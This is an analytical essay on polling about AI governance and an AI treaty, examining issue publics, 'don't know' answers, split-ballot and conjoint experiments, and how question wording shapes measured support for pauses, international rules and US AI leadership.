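National averages can hide a small group of people who follow a subject closely, which Philip Converse called an "issue public". In his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, he argued that most people have no real opinion on many issues but do have real opinions on a few, which differ from person to person. A farmer might know a lot about crop subsidies but have no view on arms control, a subject a retired naval officer might follow closely. On this account, a poll on any one issue mixes the answers of its issue public with those of everyone else.

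The issue public for AI foreign policy would consist of people who follow AI and also care how countries deal with one another over it. No survey has counted them directly, but existing figures allow a rough estimate. According to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 30% of American adults said in July and August that they followed information about foreign affairs extremely or very closely, including only 9% who said "extremely closely". The questionnaire did not include AI among its topics.

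In Puck's July survey, 4% of likely voters put AI first or second among national issues. If those voters follow foreign affairs closely at the national rate of 30%, about 1.2% of voters meet both conditions (0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012). If all of them follow foreign affairs closely, the figure is 4%. Including everyone who follows foreign affairs extremely closely, on the assumption that they also read about AI, would raise it to 9%.

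A range of 1% to 4% seems reasonable, with 9% as a generous upper limit. The calculation combines a survey of likely voters with one of all adults, and it relies on people's own accounts of how closely they follow the news, which some exaggerate. When AP-NORC asked about "U.S. involvement overseas" instead of "foreign affairs", the share who claimed to follow the topic extremely or very closely changed by ten points, to 40%. An AI crisis between the United States and China could also enlarge the group within days.

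An issue public of 1% to 4% would be 10 to 40 people in an ordinary poll of 1,000. That is too few to analyse separately, so almost any published percentage on AI treaties mainly reflects the answers of people outside the group. The Maryland battleground survey, with 19,564 respondents, would have included roughly 200 to 800 members of the group if they were as common in competitive states and districts as elsewhere. That would be enough to compare their views on a treaty with everyone else's, if the questionnaire identified them.

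People outside the issue public may still have firm views about safety or war and apply them sensibly to an AI treaty, but most would probably not notice if their government abandoned it.

### Do warnings of catastrophe mobilise people?

Some campaigners hope that warnings about human extinction will make this group much larger. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that this strategy has failed. Well-known figures had warned about catastrophic AI since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, yet by late 2025 there was no mass movement. The share of poll respondents who said they were concerned about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60%. Google searches for "AI extinction" remained very low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

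The paper offers three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A test of campaign messages on 1,063 people was consistent with these explanations. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

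The paper also has some of the few salience figures from outside the United States. In June 2025 its researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked as less of a problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

The evidence supports the claim that extinction warnings had not started a mass movement by 2025, but it is weaker on why. The message test shows which messages people responded to in a survey, but it can't separate fear of death from disbelief, and many people considered such a catastrophe unlikely. A single message also can't reproduce the effect of months of news about AI company employees resigning in protest. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and influenced opinion and policy. They reply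 that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, a serious AI accident could give extinction warnings the link to real experience they now lack.

The best evidence from late 2026 against the paper is the AP-NORC poll published in October. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll also found a widespread wish for human control, and together these results suggest that many people would be receptive to warnings about dangers larger than electricity bills. But a single poll can't show whether the autumn's warnings changed anyone's mind, and agreeing that AI is moving too fast takes far less effort than attending a meeting or changing one's vote.

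The campaign against data centres fits the paper's argument better. In New Jersey, PBS News filmed residents threatening officials with legal action over a planned project. CBS News (2026) reported that Ohio voters who opposed having a data centre in their community backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate race in which data centres were an issue. That doesn't prove the issue won him votes, since opponents of data centres mostly voted for Democrats nationwide and many in Ohio might have chosen Brown anyway. The New Jersey protests are better evidence of mobilisation, because people spent an evening taking part.

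A movement can also be too small for national polls to detect. If the number of people naming technology in Gallup's samples rose from six to seventeen, the published figure would still be 1%. But that rise would correspond to more than two million additional American adults, and a fraction of them could fill many public meetings.

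## How many people say they don't know, and what does that show?

When the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, 33% were not sure whether the United States or China was ahead in AI. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 37% of women and 29% of men were unsure, as were 38% of people who don't use AI chatbots and 28% of those who do. Republicans and Democrats were about equally unsure.

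Familiarity with the technology seems to make people slightly more likely to give an answer. Chatbot users named China exactly as often as non-users did, but they were more likely to say that the United States was ahead or that the two countries were level. More than a quarter of users still could not say. Some of them may have known a good deal about the subject, since the answer depends on whether one compares chips, chatbots or robots.

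Pew's next question asked how important it is for the United States to lead, and it had no "Not sure" option. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that the share who refused to answer or left it blank rounds to 0%. The missing option may not fully explain why so few people gave no opinion, because people need information to judge who is ahead but can rate a goal from general feelings about their country. Pew would have had to offer "Not sure" on the importance question to a random half of its sample to separate the two explanations.

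### Who is unsure about what

Other polls offer the same "not sure" option on different subjects. In a mid-September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 2% were not sure whether they approved of how Donald Trump was handling his job as president, but 29% were not sure about his handling of AI policy. The results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026), does not name the pollster. Its layout matches those of polls from two advocacy groups, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). The same firm may have conducted all three polls, but the layout is not enough to identify it.

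Other surveys found a similar gap. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 22% were unsure about Trump's handling of AI and 9% about his handling of the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. A month earlier, the polling firm Echelon Insights found only 3% unsure about his handling of foreign policy, and the same share unsure about his handling of immigration. Voters evidently don't choose "unsure" just to finish the survey quickly, because then it would be about equally common on every subject.

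Offering a "don't know" option also seems to matter more when the subject is AI. Fox News (2025) prints "Don't know" in parentheses in its results, a common sign that interviewers accept the answer without suggesting it. Fewer than 0.5% gave that answer about Trump's foreign policy, not far below the 3% that Echelon Insights found. The differences between pollsters are much larger on AI. In May 2026, Fox News asked voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, and 99% chose one or the other. *Trump and AI* had a similar question on safety and innovation, and 11% were not sure.

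The gap is even wider on questions that mention China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, almost everyone chose either developing AI carefully or developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead, 23% were not sure. The Napolitan question is harder to follow, which may explain part of the difference.

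### Treaties, pauses and military AI

The Maryland question about an AI treaty has no don't-know rate because respondents could only favour or oppose the treaty. Several other surveys let people avoid taking a side. The oldest, a survey of 2,000 Americans, is in *Appendix C* of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Question | Survey | Took no side |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is ahead in AI | Pew, 2026 | 33% |
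| How good China's AI research is | GovAI, 2019 | 26% |
| Limited regulation or strict rules as the bigger risk | Napolitan, 2026 | 23% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 20% |
| A temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 13% |
| A deal that makes China accept American AI rules | ARI, 2026 (Republicans only) | 14% |
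| More US investment in military AI | GovAI, 2019 | 12–14% |
| Cooperating with China to avoid an AI arms race | GovAI, 2019 | 13–14% |

Respondents to the GovAI survey were more willing to judge a policy than a fact. About twice as many said "I don't know" about the quality of China's research as about military spending. Lack of knowledge about China can't be the main reason, because 23% of those asked about American research instead also said they didn't know. Yet at least 86% took a position on military AI, several years before ChatGPT made AI a common topic. It is hard to believe that so many had already thought about the issue.

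The same survey suggests that "don't know" is a poor measure of how much information people have. Before answering questions on military AI and China, each respondent read a nationalist message, a message about the risks of an arms race, a message about common humanity, or, in the control group, none of these. The don't-know rate was between 12% and 14% in every group. If people had answered "don't know" mainly because they lacked information, a relevant message should have lowered the rate, although a short one might not have been enough.

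GovAI also asked whether AI would create or destroy jobs, giving some people a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years and others none. About a quarter of each group said they didn't know, though anyone weighing the evidence carefully should be less sure about the next 50 years than about the next 10.

The few comparable figures from other countries concern a much vaguer proposal than a treaty. GovAI compared its American results on whether AI and robots need careful management with those from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey. The don't-know rate was 12% in the United States and 5% in both the European Union as a whole and the United Kingdom. Within the EU it ranged from 1% in the Netherlands to 11% in Portugal.

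Among people who gave an opinion, 93% of both Europeans and Americans agreed that AI needs careful management. Among all respondents, 88% of Europeans and 82% of Americans agreed, and the whole difference came from the larger share of Americans who said they didn't know. Part of that may reflect how the surveys were run, because Eurobarometer's interviewers visited people at home, while the Americans answered online without an interviewer.

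### What happens when pollsters offer a way out

Comparisons between polls mix the effect of offering a "no opinion" option with differences in wording and sample. A split-ballot experiment avoids this by randomly giving each half of one sample a different version of the question. Schuman and Presser ran the best-known series of these experiments in the 1970s. In one, they asked Americans whether they agreed or disagreed that "the Russian leaders are basically trying to get along with America". About 15% volunteered that they didn't know when the interviewer didn't mention that option, while about 38% said they had no opinion when told they could.

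With a "don't know" option, agreement fell from roughly 50% to 39%, and disagreement from 35% to 23%. Among those who took a side, the share agreeing rose only slightly, from 59% to 63%. Schuman and Presser found this pattern on many subjects. The option typically drew an extra fifth or quarter of the sample, and usually took people from both sides in similar proportions.

Bishop and his colleagues found that more people said they had no opinion when an issue was abstract or unfamiliar. More also said so when the interviewer asked whether they had thought much about the issue than when the interviewer asked only whether they had an opinion. On some issues, the balance of opinion among those who still answered shifted enough to change what a pollster would have concluded.

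An AI treaty is abstract and unfamiliar, so many people would probably choose a no-opinion option if offered one. If 22% of the Maryland sample chose it, with the same share of supporters and opponents doing so, support would drop from 77% to 60% and opposition from 23% to 18%. Supporters would still outnumber opponents by more than three to one, but a campaigner could no longer say that three-quarters of Americans want a treaty. If the option attracted mainly people who had said "Favor" because the idea sounded pleasant, the ratio of supporters to opponents would fall too. Only an experiment on the treaty question itself could show which would happen.

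### Does the option remove made-up answers?

Pollsters who favour a no-opinion option believe that the people who choose it have no opinion to report, and there is good evidence for this. Krosnick writes in his review of the research that these people tend to know less about the subject, find it less interesting, follow the news less and consider the issue less important, all of which should make them less likely to have formed an opinion. Offering the option also sharply reduces the number of people who give views on laws that don't exist.

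If that were the whole explanation, the answers that remain should be more consistent from one interview to the next. If three-quarters of respondents had firm opinions on a yes-or-no question and the rest tossed a coin each time, 87.5% of the sample would give the same answer in two interviews (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5). If the coin-tossers all said "don't know" instead, the figure among the remaining respondents would rise to 100%.

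Researchers have looked for such an improvement and generally not found one. According to Krosnick, offering the option did not make answers more reliable, and it usually did not strengthen the links between opinions or make answers less sensitive to irrelevant features of a question. People who first said they had no opinion gave meaningful answers with some predictive value when interviewers pressed them. Krosnick, Holbrook and their colleagues later ran nine experiments in three household surveys, and again found that leaving the option out did not harm the quality of the answers.

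Krosnick's explanation is that the option also attracts people who have an opinion but would rather not do the work of reporting it, another form of satisficing. No-opinion answers become more common late in a questionnaire, and less common when researchers give people a reason to try harder. Late placement may have affected Pew's 33%. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the question about who is ahead came just after a message telling respondents that only a few questions remained. The question on rich and poor countries came before that message, and 25% were not sure about it.

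GovAI also found signs of low effort. It listed ten technologies, such as virtual assistants and industrial robots, and asked people which used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. The median respondent took 13 minutes to finish the survey. GovAI estimated with a statistical model that someone who finished five minutes faster would have ticked about 1.4 fewer of the ten. Unticked boxes therefore partly reflect haste rather than a considered "no".

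People may also say "don't know" because they feel torn, don't understand the question, think only experts are entitled to a view, or want to hide a view that would make them look bad. Mixed feelings probably explain some of the "Not sure" answers in the September survey. Among Republicans, 42% were not sure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, compared with 10% of Democrats. Yet 73% of Republicans wanted safety to come before innovation, and 42% believed that Trump put innovation first. A Republican who likes Trump but disagrees with what he seems to be doing has an opinion about AI, and can answer "Not sure" to avoid choosing between that opinion and party loyalty.

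Krosnick's evidence is strong against the idea that a "don't know" option mainly removes people who answer at random, but weaker against the broader claim that it removes non-attitudes. Someone who always favours controls on new technology would approve of an AI treaty in every interview, even if she had never heard of one before. If people like her chose "don't know" instead, the remaining answers would be no more reliable, even though the option had removed non-attitudes as its supporters intended.

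### What happens when analysts leave out the unsure

Many analysts drop the "don't know" answers and recalculate the percentages. In Pew's survey, that would raise the share who thought China was ahead from 36% to 55%, a majority only because a third of the sample had been removed.

The political scientist Adam Berinsky showed that this practice can also distort the balance of opinion. In *Silent Voices* (2004), he argued that people who say "don't know" often differ from those who answer. Some white Americans who opposed government action to integrate schools apparently said they didn't know to avoid voicing an unpopular view, so polls overstated support for integration. On welfare, the people who would gain most from government help were more likely to say "don't know", partly because they found the questions harder to answer. Polls therefore understated support for welfare programmes.

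The error from dropping unsure respondents depends on how many there are and how much they differ from the rest. In the Napolitan survey, 43% saw limited regulation as the bigger risk and 33% chose strict rules, so 57% of those who took a side were more worried about limited regulation. If only 30% of the unsure would choose limited regulation after some thought, dropping them would overstate its share by about six points (0.23 × 27), and the true figure would be a bare majority.

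*Trump and AI* lets us estimate one part of this error. Suppose Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up a third of the sample. Dropping everyone who was unsure about Trump's AI policy would leave approval at 28%, but Republicans would then be underrepresented because so many of them were unsure. If the unsure people in each group had split the same way as the rest of their group, approval would be 32%.

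The same correction sometimes changes almost nothing. Women were less sure than men about who was ahead in AI, and women who gave an answer were much more likely to name China. With equal numbers of men and women, adjusting for their different don't-know rates raises China's share of those with a view only from 54% to 55%. Women's don't-know rate was just eight points higher than men's, whereas the gap between Republicans and Democrats on Trump's AI policy was 32 points.

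These adjustments assume that an unsure Republican thinks like other Republicans, which Berinsky's work calls into question. If many of the unsure were hiding their disapproval from the pollster, or from themselves, real approval would be below 32% and might be below 28%. Group averages can't show whether unsure people differ from the rest of their group, so a careful analyst would report the unsure separately and check how the result changes under different guesses about them.

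### How much a low rate can prove

A low don't-know rate can show that undecided people are too few to overturn a result. In *Trump and AI*, 76% put safety first, 12% put innovation first and 11% were not sure. If every unsure voter had chosen innovation, safety would still have led by 76% to 23%. In the Napolitan survey, the leading answer was ahead by 43% to 33%, with 23% unsure. If everyone who was unsure had chosen the second answer, it would have led by 56% to 43%.

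This reasoning works only if respondents could easily say they were unsure. They couldn't on Pew's importance question, and they probably couldn't in the Fox News polls.

Even when people can easily say that they are unsure, the fact that few do so doesn't show that the rest had thought about the subject before. In the September survey, only 10% of Democrats were unsure about Trump's AI policy, and 86% disapproved of it. But when asked whether Trump gave priority to innovation or safety, 34% of Democrats were not sure. At least 24% of Democrats (34 minus 10) must therefore have judged his AI policy without knowing which of the two he put first. Some may have objected to other parts of it, such as its effect on jobs. But 95% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's performance as president, so many of them probably didn't need to know anything about his AI policy to oppose it.

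## How far do answers move when the wording is changed at random?

People who answer a question about AI instead of saying "don't know" may still have made up their answer on the spot. Researchers can look for such answers by randomly assigning people different wordings of the same question and comparing the results. The assignment has to be random because two separate polls almost never differ in wording alone.

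In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% said they would. Days later it put the same question, word for word, to about a third of a new sample of 1,000 adult citizens, and 61% said they would. Chance alone would not normally produce an eight-point drop in samples of that size. The earlier poll took place soon after technology leaders published an open letter calling for a pause, and people in the later poll had just answered several questions about human extinction. If YouGov had also reworded the question, readers would probably have attributed the drop to the new wording.

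In a split-ballot experiment, both groups come from the same sample, answer in the same week and see the same earlier questions. One group may still contain more supporters of a pause by chance, but researchers can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose 500 people get each version of a question and about half of each group says yes. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups typically varies by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or about 3.2 percentage points. Chance alone produces a gap of more than roughly twice that, 6.2 points, only about one time in twenty, so researchers treat smaller gaps as possible luck. This threshold rises to 7.6 points with 333 people per version and falls to 3.1 with 2,000. It is also lower when opinion is lopsided, falling to about five points if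 80% of each group of 500 says yes.

In the GovAI survey, half the sample rated the quality of China's AI research and the other half rated America's. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, 53% called China's research above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of America's. With about 1,000 people in each group, a gap larger than about four points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the seven-point gap was probably real.

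A gap below the threshold doesn't prove that wording has no effect. If two groups of 500 differ by three points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from minus three to plus nine points. The average effect can also be zero because people moved in opposite directions. If a patriotic message wins over 50 people and puts off another 50, overall support stays the same.

### An arms-race experiment from 2018

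The same GovAI survey included an early test of how Americans respond to talk of an AI race with China. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran it in June 2018 and published it in January 2019, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an "AI arms race" and investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and other systems. A control group of 510 people read nothing else. The remaining respondents read one of three messages:

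- A nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted far more government spending to keep America ahead. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- A message on the dangers of war warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, with a risk of nuclear escalation. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
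- A message on common humanity gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared a catastrophe and also thought that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race." The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even at the cost of some American advantages.

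| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Dangers of war | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

None of the messages changed agreement with either statement by more than about three points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support for military investment was slightly lower among people who had just read the case for it.

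The clearest change was in disagreement with military investment, which was six points higher among people who had read about the dangers of war. That exceeds the threshold, which is under five points here because so few people disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe report that this message reduced agreement by 27%. That figure is probably a relative drop in the average score, not a drop of 27 percentage points. If "strongly agree" counts as +2, "strongly disagree" as −2 and "I don't know" as 0, the average fell from 0.54 to 0.38, or about 30%.

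Even this result could be due to chance. Each of the three messages was compared with the control group on two statements, which makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test is about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26). Zhang and Dafoe also suggest that people who read about war were more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. The correlation between the two answers was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

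Even the control group had read about an arms race, and both statements named China and a drawback, so the messages repeated much of what everyone had just seen. The small effects might come from this repetition, or from Americans already having views that a paragraph could not shift. The experiment tested the effect of saying more about the race. Measuring the effect of mentioning it at all would require a group that had read nothing about a race.

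### Three ways to ask about a pause

YouGov's later poll, in April 2023, was a split-ballot experiment. It asked one group only whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". A second group first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". A third group read about the letter and about critics who said it overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research.

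The plain question found 57% support and 22% opposition, compared with 61% and 19% when the question mentioned the letter, and 60% and 20% when it mentioned both the letter and its critics. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested."

This is evidence that people did not make up their answers entirely on the spot. If they had relied only on the words in front of them, mentioning a thousand worried experts should have raised support sharply, and mentioning the critics should have reversed much of that increase. In the Cold War experiment on communist reporters, asking one other question first nearly doubled support. Nothing like that happened here, so most respondents must have already had some attitude of their own, if only a general unease about AI.

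But groups of about 333 are too small to show that the wording had no effect. The letter's true effect could plausibly have been anything from a drop of three or four points in support to a rise of eleven or twelve. Mentioning the critics could have lowered support for the pause by as much as eight points, or not at all. The earlier questions may also have hidden part of the letter's effect. Everyone had already said how likely they thought AI was to end the human race, so even people who got the plain question had been thinking about catastrophe.

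People who felt uneasy about AI, or who favoured controls on new technology in general, could also have supported all three versions without having an opinion on a pause. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "some kinds of AI development" meant. No version said who would enforce a pause, and the only drawback raised was the critics' warning, in the third version, about AI research and its benefits. No version mentioned China either, so respondents who had never considered that Chinese companies might continue while American ones stopped were given no reason to consider it.

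The same poll also shows that people can be much less consistent than the pause figures suggest. Early in the questionnaire, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, and 46% about AI doing so. Anyone who is worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be worried that humanity will end. YouGov's explanation is that naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern. Everyone got the general question first, so question order may also have contributed.

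Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans about the pause in the same month, using more neutral wording. It attributed the letter to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and the opposing view to other technology leaders. 51% of respondents supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

Rethink Priorities thinks the neutral wording may explain the lower support. That is plausible, but comparing separate polls with different samples can't confirm it. The neutral answers could explain the whole gap only if they came disproportionately from supporters, because among people who took a side, 67% favoured the pause, compared with 75% of those who read about the letter and its critics in YouGov's poll. Supporters clearly outnumbered opponents in both polls. Rethink Priorities also warned that the subject was probably new to most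 respondents and that more work was needed to make sure it was not collecting "pseudo-opinions" (another name for non-attitudes).

### Varying the features of a rule

Changing one sentence at a time is a slow way to learn what people want from an AI agreement, so researchers who want to test several features at once use a conjoint experiment. They show each respondent two invented proposals side by side, with randomly chosen features, and ask which one the respondent prefers. The features are combined at random, so if people choose proposals with inspections more often than those without, the inspections must be the reason.

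Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment of this kind in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply at either the national or the international level.

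People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12.5 points. The gap understates this preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, about 61% must have chosen safety. The other two features mattered much less. Government rules had an advantage of about three points over rules from technology firms, as did international rules over national ones.

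The averages conceal large differences between countries. The table gives the number of percentage points by which each feature raised or lowered the chance that people chose a proposal:

| Country | Safety, not innovation | Government, not firms | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| Germany | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| United States | +17 | +3 | 0 |
| South Africa | +14 | −3 | +7 |
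| Brazil | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| India | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| China | +1 | +10 | −4 |

Some of the small figures could be due to chance, including the preference for safety in India and China and the results on government rules in India and South Africa. The estimates for India, South Africa and Britain are also less precise because those samples had few less educated respondents, and Lundgren and Tallberg had to count some of them up to about 16 or 17 times each to make the samples representative.

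Americans cared a good deal about a rule's purpose, but making the rule international changed its popularity by only 0.4 points (±1.3). This suggests that much of the 77% support for a treaty in the Maryland polling may have come from people who wanted AI regulated and would have liked a national law just as well. An average near zero could also hide a group that prefers international rules and an equally large group that dislikes them. People in China preferred national rules, strongly so for warfare, so international rules had no advantage in either of the two countries that an AI treaty would need most.

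Across all seven countries, though, international rules had a larger advantage for warfare (five points) than for the workplace or policing (about two points each). This difference makes sense because weapons cross borders more readily than workplace rules do, and it suggests that at least some respondents were thinking about the subject.

Respondents also rated every proposal on a seven-point scale, and the ratings differed far less than the choices. The implied average rating is about 4.5 for the least popular combination (technology firms write national rules to promote innovation) and about 4.8 for the most popular (governments write international rules to promote safety). People who have to choose between two proposals will use whatever differences they can see, even if they mildly approve of both. A 17-point effect on choices therefore doesn't mean a government would gain 17 points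 of support by rewriting its policy.

The experiment also produced some of the best evidence that people make up answers on the spot. Respondents chose "Proposal 1" 55.8% of the time, although the labels were assigned at random. Being listed first therefore raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by nearly 12 points, almost as much as aiming at safety did and four times as much as being international did. If some choices were automatic picks of the first proposal and the rest were unaffected by order, about 12% of choices were automatic (0.116 + 0.884 × 0.5 = 0.558). The order did not distort the comparisons between features, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

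Some preferences also grew during the survey. Respondents answered sets of questions on the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. The preference for government rules was close to zero in whichever set came first, but about four points higher in the second set and three points higher in the third. The preference for international rules was nearly three points stronger in the third set than in the first. The preference for safety showed no reliable change. People seem to have started with a view about safety but worked out some of their views about institutions as they answered.

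About 39% of the sample failed a demanding attention test, which checked whether they had read a question to the end. If all of them had chosen proposals at random, removing them would have raised the safety effect from 12.5 points to about 20. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that removing them made the preferences only slightly stronger, so many of them must have paid some attention to the proposals.

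### Who joins, who leads and who enforces

Lundgren and Tallberg's "international level" could mean almost anything, from a few allies sharing standards to a worldwide treaty with inspectors. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, tested more specific agreements. Between June and August 2024 they surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. They varied four features of each agreement at random:

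- how many of the world's 195 countries would take part, from 40 to 160;
- whether the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together would lead the drafting;
- whether enforcement would be global, multilateral, domestic or absent;
- whether the agreement would deal with user data, jobs, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general.

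Broad participation was strongly popular, people across the six countries preferred the United Nations as leader, and agreements with some enforcement were more popular than agreements with none. These preferences are sensible, because an agreement that leaves out most countries is easier to evade and one without enforcement relies on trust. Gallego and colleagues had expected people might see American or Chinese leadership as self-serving.

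Agreements to protect user data were the most popular, even though autonomous weapons and job losses came up most often when respondents ranked their concerns about AI directly. Gallego and colleagues suggest, without being sure, that people may expect rules to work better for privacy than for weapons. Privacy is also more familiar, so people may find it easier to picture an agreement on it.

The experiment's closest test of Chinese participation was letting China lead the drafting. Americans could reasonably dislike that and still insist that China sign an agreement drafted by others. An agreement among 160 countries would probably include China, but respondents had to infer this. Opinion on enforcement is likewise only a rough guide to opinion on verification, because inspectors can detect cheating even if nobody has the power to punish it.

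### Changes of substance and changes of packaging

Some changes in wording change the proposal itself, so a change in support isn't always a sign of non-attitudes. A treaty with inspections, for example, is a different proposal from one without them. A voter who distrusts China might oppose a treaty that relies on promises but support one that lets inspectors into data centres. Her opinion is more precise than "I favour a treaty". A poll that found no difference in support between the two treaties would be more worrying than one that found a difference.

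A change of substance alters what a government would do or what would follow from it, while a change of packaging alters only how the pollster presents the same policy. A change is packaging if someone with a firm opinion, who already knows every relevant fact in both versions, would have no reason to answer them differently.

The order of two proposals on a screen is packaging, and so is the choice to call a deal an "agreement" or an "accord" when its provisions are the same, because neither would change an informed person's preference. The number of participating countries, the length of a pause and the power to inspect are substance.

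YouGov's mention of the open letter counts as packaging under this rule because a well-informed person would already have known about the letter. Someone who had not heard of it could still change her answer for a good reason, since the fears of a thousand technology leaders are some evidence of danger. That change would still show that her opinion had not been settled, so packaging can reveal a non-attitude even in people who are not careless or easily led.

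Statements about a policy's drawbacks are the hardest to classify as packaging or substance. In the GovAI survey, cooperation with China came with the warning that America might have to give up some advantages. If every workable agreement would require this, the warning is packaging, because an informed person would already have taken it into account. But if some agreements would avoid it, the warning describes a worse agreement and is therefore substance. Supporters and opponents of a treaty will disagree about which is true, and so about which version of the question is fair.

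A small change in wording can also alter what people assume about the rest of the proposal. "A treaty with China" might make them imagine weaker enforcement than "an international treaty" would, even if the pollster meant to change only the list of members. Researchers try to achieve information equivalence, meaning that the versions differ only in the feature under test. Lundgren and Tallberg used labels of similar length and began each set of questions with a balanced account of benefits and risks. Stating the important details in every version is an even better safeguard, because it leaves respondents less to fill in for themselves.

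Pollsters should also look for answers that stay the same when the substance of a question changes. GovAI asked each of three random groups about either AI, robots, or both, and 81% to 84% of each group agreed that the technology required careful management. Hardly anyone is against careful management, so respondents may have been agreeing with that phrase and paying little attention to the technology, though they may also have thought that AI and robots needed equal care. The evidence that Americans distinguish between aims for AI rules is much stronger, because respondents consistently preferred either safety or innovation to the other even though both sound attractive.

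A pollster could test the Maryland treaty question both ways at once. A random half of the sample would read about a treaty with inspections and the other half about one without. Within each half, people would also be randomly assigned to read "treaty" or "binding agreement", with the same explanation of what countries would have to do. In a survey as large as the one in the battleground states and districts, the threshold for either comparison would be a little over one point. If inspections changed support by ten points and the noun changed it by one, most respondents were apparently judging the proposal. If the noun made the larger difference, a politician would be unwise to rely on the 77%.

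## Why do polls seem to favour both winning the race and slowing down?

In polls, Americans appear to want their country to lead the world in AI and also to want AI to slow down. In RAND's 2025 survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership above the middle of the scale. In AP-NORC's poll of September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Most pairs of results like this have simpler explanations than people making up their answers.

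Comparing separate polls can suggest why their results differ, but it can't prove a cause as a randomised test can. The polls largely agree on the pace of AI, at least. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought so in February. The political research firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% in March, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the details of the AP-NORC poll.

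| Poll | Sample and pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults; research organisation | Importance of US leadership in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest) | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults; research centre | How important it is "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing" AI | Extremely 22%, very 21%, somewhat 34%, not too 13%, not at all 9% |
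| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults; news agency and research organisation | Importance of competing with countries like China, as a government priority on AI | Slightly under half said extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, in the same poll | As above | Pace of AI development in the US | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults; research centre | Pace at which AI is advancing | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
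| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 6,594 people; political research firm | Feeling about the "current pace" of AI | Too fast 57%, right pace 26%, too slowly 2%, not sure 15% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | US adults; polling company | Pace of AI advancement | Too fast 71%, too slowly 2% |

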